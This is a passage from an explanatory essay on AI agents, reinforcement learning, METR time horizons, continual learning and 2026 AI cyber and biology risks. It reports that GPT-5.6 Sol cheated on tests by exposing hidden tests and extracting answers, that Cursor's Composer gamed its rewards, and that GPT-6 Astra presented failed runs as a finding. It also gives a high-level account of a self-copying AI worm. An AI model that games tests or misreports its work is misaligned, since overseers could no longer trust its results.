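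Later that year, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) linked these systems to programs like Soar, which researchers had been writing since the 1980s to model the mind. Those programs used explicit rules to select actions and kept different kinds of memory in separate stores. Sumers and colleagues divided an agent's long-term memory into episodic (what happened), semantic (facts about the world) and procedural (how to do things). Procedural memory included both the model's weights and the agent's code. At each step, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

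This looks quite like the modular design LeCun published a year earlier. But LeCun's modules have to be differentiable, whereas a language-model agent's memory can be a folder of text files, and a single language model can do most of the other modules' jobs.

### Planning moves into the model

In 2023, designers put much of the planning into the surrounding program because the models did not plan reliably on their own. AutoGPT made GPT-4 fill in fields labelled "plan" and "criticism" before every command, and Voyager used a separate model call to check the work. From late 2024, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks trained models to do more of the planning and checking without being told.

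OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, on the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish its training method in detail, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek's software gives the model a problem with a known answer and has it write a group of attempts. A simple program then checks each final answer. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, the software calculates its advantage, which says how much better it did than the rest of the group:

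$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four of 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each attempt's advantage is its difference from the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is about 1.73 for a right attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from correctness. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

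This calculation has no term for planning, but attempts that go back and correct a mistake are more likely to end correctly, so training favours them. DeepSeek applied the method to a model that had not first been trained on worked examples of reasoning. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%, its answers became much longer, and it began to stop partway through and reconsider earlier steps. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) found such passages in the model's output from before this training too, so reinforcement learning probably strengthened a habit that the model had picked up from human writing.

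The same method works for whole runs of an agent. The model may take 100 actions in a software project, and the reward depends on whether the tests pass at the end. A run with an error fails if the model leaves the error unrepaired, but can succeed if the model fixes it. LeCun argued that errors build up, and training on this reward directly teaches the model to repair a larger share of them.

It also requires a reliable checker, which most work doesn't have. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, had accelerated. It warned that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

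### Hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents' time horizons in hours of skilled human work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt its tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human time for most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then gives the AI model a scaffold with tools, runs it six times on each task and fits a curve. In a simple form, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

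$$P=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which P is one half, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks no longer than a quarter of h.

The hours measure how difficult a task is, not how long the agent can run, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, so a second attempt at a failed task is less likely to succeed than the first. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each try had an independent 50% chance, five tries would produce at least one success 97% of the time, but GPT-5 would not have completed much more than two-thirds of these tasks however many times it tried.

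In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had found that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the result more loosely, as tasks that take a person about a work week.

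Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier update, had estimated the same pace and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computing power. The November figures do not yet show a slowdown.

The trend is better established than any single number. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5 and, as Cotra notes, from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The test had too few long tasks to distinguish between the best models, and METR warned that results above 16 hours on it were unreliable. The new set has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates, according to Faisal.

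Two outside analyses tested METR's statistics. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically too long or too short. The analysis could not rule out that METR had used stronger testers for harder tasks, which would also affect the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's chart need not be equal gains in ability.

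Cheating also complicates the measurement. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. The model, which reads and writes code, failed in the same way as OpenAI's boat that circled for points.

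Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models saw poorly. METR puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Models have since improved at using screens. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Better vision may matter more for computer use than it did for GPT-4's exams, because an agent that misreads the screen will click the wrong button.

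### Work without an answer key

In the November update, METR also set tasks that a program cannot mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, though, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was "clearly below" it.

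Epoch AI ran a harsher test by giving models its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best two models met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Hong and colleagues stress that the models still failed, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

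In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It didn't notice its mistake and presented the failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic test would have caught a crash, but the agent got no signal in this task that its conclusion was wrong, and more tools would not have helped much.

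In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

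The result "none on any task" overstates the models' weakness. Before the October test, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Models will keep failing every task on a test that drops the ones they can do. Their scores and specific mistakes are more informative than the count of zero.

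Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes the time horizon more broadly. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on real tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The extrapolation is the weak point, since Naam infers horizons from a general index of AI capability instead of comparing the same models on METR's tasks. The 80% threshold also gives shorter horizons than METR's usual 50% would. But according to Faisal, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original set. Even a much smaller gap than Naam's would mean that METR's hours do not translate directly into hours of office work, which METR also says.

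Both kinds of result fit the way developers train these models. Agents are strongest where a computer can check whether they have succeeded, and weaker where a person has to judge whether the question was worth asking. It is unclear whether fixing this weakness requires a new architecture or better ways of rewarding judgement. Fable 5.2's 17-point lead over Astra suggests that systems of the same general kind can differ greatly in this respect.

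### Is a model with a code interpreter still a language model?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic software, which manipulates explicit symbols according to exact rules. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he called for such hybrids, known as neurosymbolic AI. By 2025 the leading chatbots could run Python code, and in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) Marcus cited them as support for his view. A Python interpreter is symbolic software, and so is Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. On this view, companies quietly returned to symbolic software after spending billions trying to do without it.

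Some evidence supports him. Tools raised Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam by about half, and an interpreter is much more reliable for long calculations than a network working alone. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools. But it had little data from before reasoning models, and it thinks the result may reflect a focus on other set-ups in recent training.

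The reply is that the model does the part researchers used to find hard. It decides whether a problem needs code, writes the program, reads the result and tries something else if the answer looks wrong. GPT-4 wrote the symbolic programs in Voyager's library. AlphaGeometry is a hybrid in a stronger sense, because Google DeepMind's engineers built a special program to do the geometrical deduction. DeepSeek's model reached 71% on the AIME without a code interpreter, which is evidence against the idea that a network needs a symbolic engine to reason in several steps.

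Marcus is right about what the products contain, but it doesn't follow that the symbolic part supplies the intelligence. People use calculators for long division without concluding that the calculator understands the problem. The two sides often misunderstand each other because they mean different things by going "beyond language models".

| Position | What counts as going beyond language models | Does a programming agent count? |
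|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Joining a network to software that follows exact symbolic rules | Yes, once it can run code |
| LeCun | Learning to predict abstract states of the world, and planning by searching over those predictions | No, because the network still learned mainly by predicting tokens |
| People who think language models are enough | Replacing the general network, or adding a specially built reasoning component | No, because the model directs ordinary software |

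By Marcus's definition, AI has already gone beyond language models, and the extra part is free software that comes with many computers. If dangerous AI must be a hybrid in this sense, that requirement won't delay anyone. LeCun's definition implies that current kinds of agents will stop improving at tasks that require foresight. Agents can now complete longer software tasks with checkable results, but this is evidence against his prediction only for that kind of work.

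## From 2025: learning from experience and the search for a successor

An agent that works on one company's code for a month ends with the same weights it had on the first day. Anything it has learned is in its notes or its context window. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. Since 2025, several prominent people in AI have argued that this inability, or something close to it, is the main thing that separates language models from human-level AI. They want continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without a new training run by the developer. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines it more loosely as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, which could also cover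 a product whose developer retrains it often.

### What the critics want

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objected that language models learn to mimic people. He said they have no goal in the outside world, so nothing that happens to them can show that they were wrong.

David Silver, Sutton's former doctoral student, led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind and worked on AlphaZero. In a talk reported by Physics World, he said that giving a machine existing human knowledge does not answer the deepest question, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems". According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026), Silver has argued that reinforcement learning is the only way to an AI that surpasses human knowledge. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence,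 raised over $1 billion in April 2026, according to Transformer, and has no product yet. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of the company's investors, Huang and Lin describe a system with no pretraining and nobody to imitate. It would learn everything from basic movements to new science "in a world built to teach it".

The main difficulty is giving the system a world to learn in. AlphaZero could learn Go from scratch because Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Nobody has a comparable simulator for running a hospital or discovering a drug.

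Patel is less hostile to language models and expects continual learning to be added to them gradually. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he describes a dinner with a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the dinner said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that most jobs consist of hundreds of such small tasks, which change from day to day. He argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each task they do.

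Patel also points to the practice environments that AI companies pay for, which teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that if models will soon learn such things on the job, this spending is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. He accepts that teaching a common tool once, for everybody, is efficient, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

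The inference is weaker than it looks, because a company that expected continual learning in three years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel now, and several companies are competing for the same customers. The spending does suggest that in 2025 the companies did not expect their next few models to learn these skills unaided.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, puts more emphasis on generalisation. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people do, and he pictured a superintelligence as something like a very bright student who goes out and learns jobs. Transformer quotes him as saying that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

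A machine can satisfy one of these critics without satisfying the others. Waymo's driving system learns from experience, but according to Transformer it has needed more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. Sutton and Silver might approve of where its knowledge comes from, but Sutskever could object, as LeCun has, that teenagers learn to drive with far less practice. A language model that permanently remembered every correction from its users would address much of Patel's complaint but none of Sutton's.

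### Why new lessons damage old ones

A developer can run gradient descent on a model at any time, but each weight contributes to many answers, so a change that improves one can make the others worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

It can happen with just two weights. Suppose a courier firm predicts delivery times by adding one number for every parcel and another if the address is rural:

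$$\text{days}=w_1+w_2\times\text{rural}$$

Here "rural" is 1 for a rural address and 0 for a city address. The firm starts with both weights at zero and trains on rural deliveries, which take five days. Gradient descent raises the two weights equally, to 2.5 each. The firm then opens in the city, where deliveries take one day, and trains only on city deliveries. The second weight has no effect on city predictions, so training changes only the first, lowering it from 2.5 to 1. City predictions are now right, but the rural prediction has dropped from 5 days to 3.5, although rural deliveries still take five days.

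Weights of 1 and 4 would predict both correctly, and the firm would find them by training on a mixture of old and new deliveries. This remedy, called replay, works well but requires the firm to keep its old data and go on processing it. Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. If the penalty is as strong as the prediction error, the first weight settles at 1.75. The firm then predicts 1.75 days for the city and 4.25 for the country, each wrong by three-quarters of a day. The penalty keeps the firm from reaching the correct weights because it applies to each weight separately, and here one has to rise as the other falls.

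Continual learning already works for some narrow jobs. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used Bosch's maintenance data from 25 product configurations over five years. The machines produced too much sensor data to store it all and retrain repeatedly. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. But the factory's task stayed the same and it was clear what counted as a correct prediction, whereas an office agent also has to decide which of its experiences to learn from.

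### Learning from users

The most direct method is to fine-tune the model on its own experience. A basic reinforcement learning update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where θ is the weights, η is the size of the step, and π is the probability the model gave to response y in situation x. A is the response's advantage, or relative success, as in DeepSeek's method.

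At least one company does this with a model on sale. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in programming agent, Composer. In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS, it described a system it calls real-time RL. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain the cycle:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Turn the users' reactions into rewards.
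3. Adjust all the model's weights.
4. Run tests to check that the new version is not worse in some unexpected way.
5. Release it and start again.

A cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor had already used a cycle of one and a half to two hours for a model that suggests code as the user types. That model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

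The rewards had loopholes. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was never penalised for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems, and argue that cheating is easier to catch in live use than in simulation because users complain.

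Whether this is continual learning depends on the definition. Experience after deployment changes the weights, but the developer runs the training and decides what counts as a reward. Composer also learns what suits its users in general. The signal is so noisy that each update needs a very large batch of interactions, so one engineer's explanation of, say, an odd billing rule has practically no effect. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations.

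### Learning while reading

Test-time training puts a small learner inside the network and lets its weights change as the model reads. The network turns each token into a key, which is what a later query will look up, and a value, which is what the lookup should return. The learner M is a small memory network, and after each token it takes a step of gradient descent:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla\left\|M_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\right\|^2$$

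Suppose the memory returns 0 for a key whose value should be 10. With a step size that halves the error at each reading, it returns 5 after one reading, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three. The correction is large when the text is surprising and shrinks as the text becomes familiar.

Behrouz and colleagues compared one such model with other networks of 1.3 billion weights. It averaged 55.6% on tests of language and common sense, compared to 53.4% for a standard transformer, but was slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

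*Titans* (2025), from Google, added two things to the rule. In the notation of *Decision Titan* (2026), which applied the method to reinforcement learning, the update looks roughly like this:

$$S_t=\gamma_t S_{t-1}-\eta_t\nabla\mathcal{L}_t,\qquad M_t=(1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}+S_t$$

ℒ is the memory's error, and its gradient measures surprise. S is momentum, which carries surprise forward so that the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event. The forgetting gate α erases part of the memory's contents. The network sets α, γ and η for each token, and it learns when to store and when to forget during ordinary training. *Decision Titan* reports that an agent with this memory could remember an instruction over long periods in a simple maze where it had to wait before using it.

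An independent test of Titans was less encouraging. Google had not published its code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the system on a small scale in *Titans Revisited*. The memory usually helped. In film recommendation, it raised the model's score for ranking the right film from 0.34 to 0.44, close to the 0.45 of an established system. In a test of filling in missing words in news articles, the model was 5.5% accurate with the memory and 5.2% without it, while an ordinary transformer was 5.6% accurate.

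Di Nepi and colleagues then tested whether the system could learn after training by freezing everything except the memory and letting it update on new articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more passes it slowly fell. They suspect that the frozen part of the network kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. Changing the weights produced no useful learning in this test, though the models were tiny and a larger one might do better.

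Behrouz, who also worked on *Titans*, writes with colleagues in *Nested Learning* that knowledge acquired by test-time training does not persist once the context is gone. By design, the memory starts each new document in its original state, so these methods do the job of a long context window with less computation but do not give the model lasting memory of what it reads.

### Fast and slow memories

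*Nested Learning* tries to make some of the learning last longer. In a transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the layers that hold most of the factual knowledge never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues replace each of those layers with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. A block with interval C follows the rule

$$\theta_{i+1}=\begin{cases}\theta_i-\eta\sum_{t=i-C+1}^{i}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_i;x_t)&\text{if }C\text{ divides }i\\ \theta_i&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

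so one block might change every 512 tokens and another only every few thousand. When a fast block overwrites something, a slower one may still hold it, and training can pass the knowledge back. The full design, HOPE, adds a version of Titans that also adjusts its own way of learning as it reads.

The researchers converted two Llama 3 language models to this scheme and trained them a little further. Both models then sorted texts into categories introduced a few at a time, such as the kinds of request a bank's customers make. They were more accurate than both the same models without the new blocks and models trained with elastic weight consolidation.

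Another test is closer to what Patel has in mind. The models had to learn to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context. An ordinary model did reasonably well when it learned only one of the languages. When it learned both, one after the other, its performance fell to about what pretraining alone gave it. HOPE with three extra levels of memory also learned both in sequence, and it almost matched the ordinary model's single-language performance.

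HOPE also kept its accuracy on a test of finding and combining facts in up to ten million tokens, but only after fine-tuning on that kind of task. Without fine-tuning, small models of every type did much worse. These tests differ from a month in a job because they had known answers and set material, and nobody has shown that the scheme works in a model of commercial size. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applied the self-adjusting part to image networks and found it unstable until the researchers limited the size of its steps.

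### What other networks change

HOPE belongs to a larger family of networks that try to do without full attention. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state-space model such as Mamba instead carries a summary of fixed size from one token to the next:

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t$$

Here h is the summary, x is the new token and y is the output. A controls how much of the old summary to keep, and B how much of the new token to add. Doubling the length of the text only doubles the computation. But a summary of fixed size cannot hold everything, so hybrid models keep some attention layers.

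Behrouz and colleagues compared several designs. The common-sense scores below are for networks with 1.3 billion weights. The other columns come from a separate test of finding details in about 16,000 tokens.

| Network | Language and common sense | One hidden number | One of several labelled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.4% | 94.2% | 61.4% |
| RWKV-7, a recurrent network | 55.3% | 12.6% | 9.6% |
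| Titans | 56.8% | 75.4% | 8.2% |
| HOPE | 58.0% | 78.2% | 14.8% |

Samba, a hybrid of attention and a recurrent network, averaged 54.5% in the first column. So the design changed general language ability by a few points, but the transformer was far ahead on exact recall, which a programming agent needs when it has to find one line in a long file. When the researchers kept attention and added only the slow and fast blocks, recall was about as good as the transformer's.

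The transformer did much worse than HOPE on one kind of problem, parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. This is easy for anything that can keep a running answer and flip it at each one. The transformer scored 46.4% on one set of strings and 0% on another. HOPE scored 100% on both, as did the LSTM, a recurrent design from the 1990s that fell out of favour largely because it cannot process a whole training text in parallel. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps in one run.

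That is a real difference in ability, but a language model can get round it by writing down the running answer after each digit. These results suggest that leaving the transformer mostly changes how much computing a model needs and the balance between recall and step-by-step tracking, but they come from small networks and from researchers testing their own designs. Companies with more to spend are still looking for a successor. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the original transformer paper, to study new architectures.

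### Can a model copy the act of learning?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of future AGI, thinks there is a deeper obstacle. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, posted in March 2026, he begins with two examples of what he considers real learners. AlphaZero improved over millions of games, and its later discoveries built on earlier ones. A person who enters a profession at 15 sees it differently at 35, and no set of notes given to the 15-year-old would have the same effect as those 20 years of experience.

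Byrnes then asks whether a transformer could acquire this ability by imitation. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict each move of a reinforcement learning program as the program learns the Atari game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million rounds of improvement. They then freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer may copy the program well at any stage it has seen. But to copy the improvement, it would have to reproduce with fixed weights what the program achieved by changing its weights a million times, each change depending on the last. Byrnes thinks this is practically impossible, because the only realistic way to find out where a learning algorithm ends up is to run it, which is no longer imitation.

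By the same reasoning, a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after studying category theory for a month. It cannot imitate the learning he does during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to a subject nobody has written about. Byrnes does not conclude that language models are stupid or that they cannot reach superintelligence.

A commenter offered as a counterexample a transformer that was trained on the record of another program's learning and then seemed to learn by itself. Byrnes proposed testing this by cutting the record off before the other program had finished improving, and seeing whether the transformer did better than anything in the record. The commenter first thought that a graph in the paper showed this, then agreed that he had misread it. Byrnes said that watching a friend beat a video game can teach somebody to beat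 that game without teaching them how to learn games.

The most serious reply is that a model doesn't need to change its weights if it can learn within a long context. It could work out what a matrix is, write a good explanation, and use it from then on. Byrnes answers with another thought experiment. He imagines removing all linear algebra from a model's training data and putting a textbook on the subject in its context. Each run of the network would process the textbook with the same weights, and would have only a fixed number of layers to get from matrices to eigenvectors. He argues that the model's own notes wouldn't help, because they would only add more text like the textbook to the context.

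In the parity problem, one written digit can carry the result of a long chain of steps into the next run, so text can sometimes remove the limit on depth. Byrnes's argument requires the stronger claim that no text could do the same for a rich new concept. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, though he agreed that current models were bad at this. Nobody has tested this. Byrnes also cited reports of models struggling in unusual code bases, but those date from early 2026 or before. The Manchu and Kalamang result supports Byrnes's claim somewhat, since the ordinary model could not keep two new subjects apart in its context.

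Even if Byrnes is right, it is unclear how much new learning a dangerous system would need. He says that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. His argument means that the success of programming agents is not evidence of learning, but it also implies that an agent can do a day of skilled work without learning anything new. The same commenter made this point about AI research, saying there may be plenty of improvements left that require no new concepts.

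Frequent retraining is another possible substitute. An unnamed reader of Patel's essay imagines tens of thousands of copies of a model at work, which together identify the skills they lack, build practice tasks and train on them. The model might need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn faster, because so many copies would be collecting it. Composer is a modest, human-run version of this. The reader also points out that nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars to learn how to win one. Retraining therefore works best for skills that can be practised many times with a clear result, including much of hacking, and is poorly suited to rare, long undertakings.

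Byrnes replies that this kind of learning would come from the program that gathers data and updates the weights, and so is not a counterexample to his claim about imitation. He separately doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into itself, but he presents this as a belief and ends the argument by saying that time will tell.

Finally, AI companies may build a continual learner once other improvements slow down, perhaps with AI doing much of the work. Patel expected in December 2025 that a company would release something it called a continual learner within a year, and that human-level continual learning would take another five to ten years. The same reader thinks automated research could fit five to 15 years of progress into one to three, assuming it makes research about five times faster. Patel finds it implausible that a system without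 a child's ability to learn could discover the algorithm for it. But a research system can run thousands of experiments on how to produce an ability it lacks, provided the experiments give a clear measure of success, as the tests of Titans and HOPE did, at least for small models.

Byrnes is closer to his critics on this point than the title of his post suggests. He expects that somebody will eventually write a real continual learning algorithm, with its own rules for changing its weights. He argues about which method will produce it but leaves the timing open.

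## By 2026: dangers shown by systems built around language models

An AI that never learns anything new can still do great damage with skills it already has. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that it had built such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes as a general-purpose language model. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld it from general sale and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software first.

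Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Gary Marcus advocates hybrid systems, but he did not say that a language model must be harmless. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he called the question of whether Mythos counts as AGI a red herring, because AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm. What AI needs in order to cause harm depends on the kind of harm.

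### Breaking into computers

An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence, treats these as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion about each.

Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit known weaknesses. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some testers had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5.

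The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so these organisations were also searching much harder than before. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview had a clearer advantage in separating real flaws from false alarms, because it could often prove that a flaw was real by exploiting it.

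The benchmarks consist almost entirely of text and code. Depending on the test, a model receives source code, a written description of a flaw, a set of server logs or access to a simulated network, and it responds with code and commands. Some of OpenAI's tests also allow web browsing. None of the tasks Epoch AI describes involves a photograph, a video or a physical device. Mythos Preview and its competitors can take in images, so these are not strictly results for text-only models, but the tasks don't seem to require vision.

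Later models have gone further. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. The test measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 real flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. On a harder test, ExploitGym, Astra exploited 42.4% of the flaws. The test's designers estimate that only 60% to 70% of them permit a full exploit, so Astra may have exploited about two-thirds of those it could. ExploitGym switches off standard security protections by default.

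A real target has several layers of defence and people watching it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this with simulated networks where an agent must complete a long chain of steps. AISI reported a significant improvement on these simulations in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. According to Epoch, the released version completed one network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. But Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

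The language model in a dangerous system doesn't have to be one of the largest. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) built by researchers at the University of Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere. It runs on a freely downloadable model from 2025, small enough for a single graphics processor, and uses the machines it captures to run more copies of that model. It detected weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them in about 53% of cases and then copied itself in 88%, so the whole sequence succeeded about 37% of the time. The researchers had given it ready-made tools for copying itself, so the model did not invent every part of the attack. A worm can still spread if it fails often, because other copies can try again.

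In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in attacks by people using AI agents. A rise in attacks is better evidence of how many criminals have adopted the tools than of what the best model can do. Still, those criminals needed only a language model and a scaffold that anybody can download, not a new architecture.

### Designing proteins

Biology better supports the sceptics' case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. Researchers have usually designed proteins with neural networks trained specifically on proteins. If dangerous biological work required such a network, a language model alone would not be enough.

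In November 2026, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the company reported that its general-purpose models could do a good part of this work with reasoning and ordinary code. The first laboratory experiment concerned binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the division of labour:

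1. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structure of a target and designed the shape of a small protein to fit it.
2. Specialised models supplied amino-acid sequences meant to fold into that shape.
3. Specialised models also screened the results and chose which ones to test.
4. OpenAI's partner, the protein company Onava, tested them in the laboratory.

Of 322 protein designs made with GPT-6, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) gives the results for each target. They varied widely, with 18 successes for the protein IL-17A and only one for TrkA. RFdiffusion, a specialised design network, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments.

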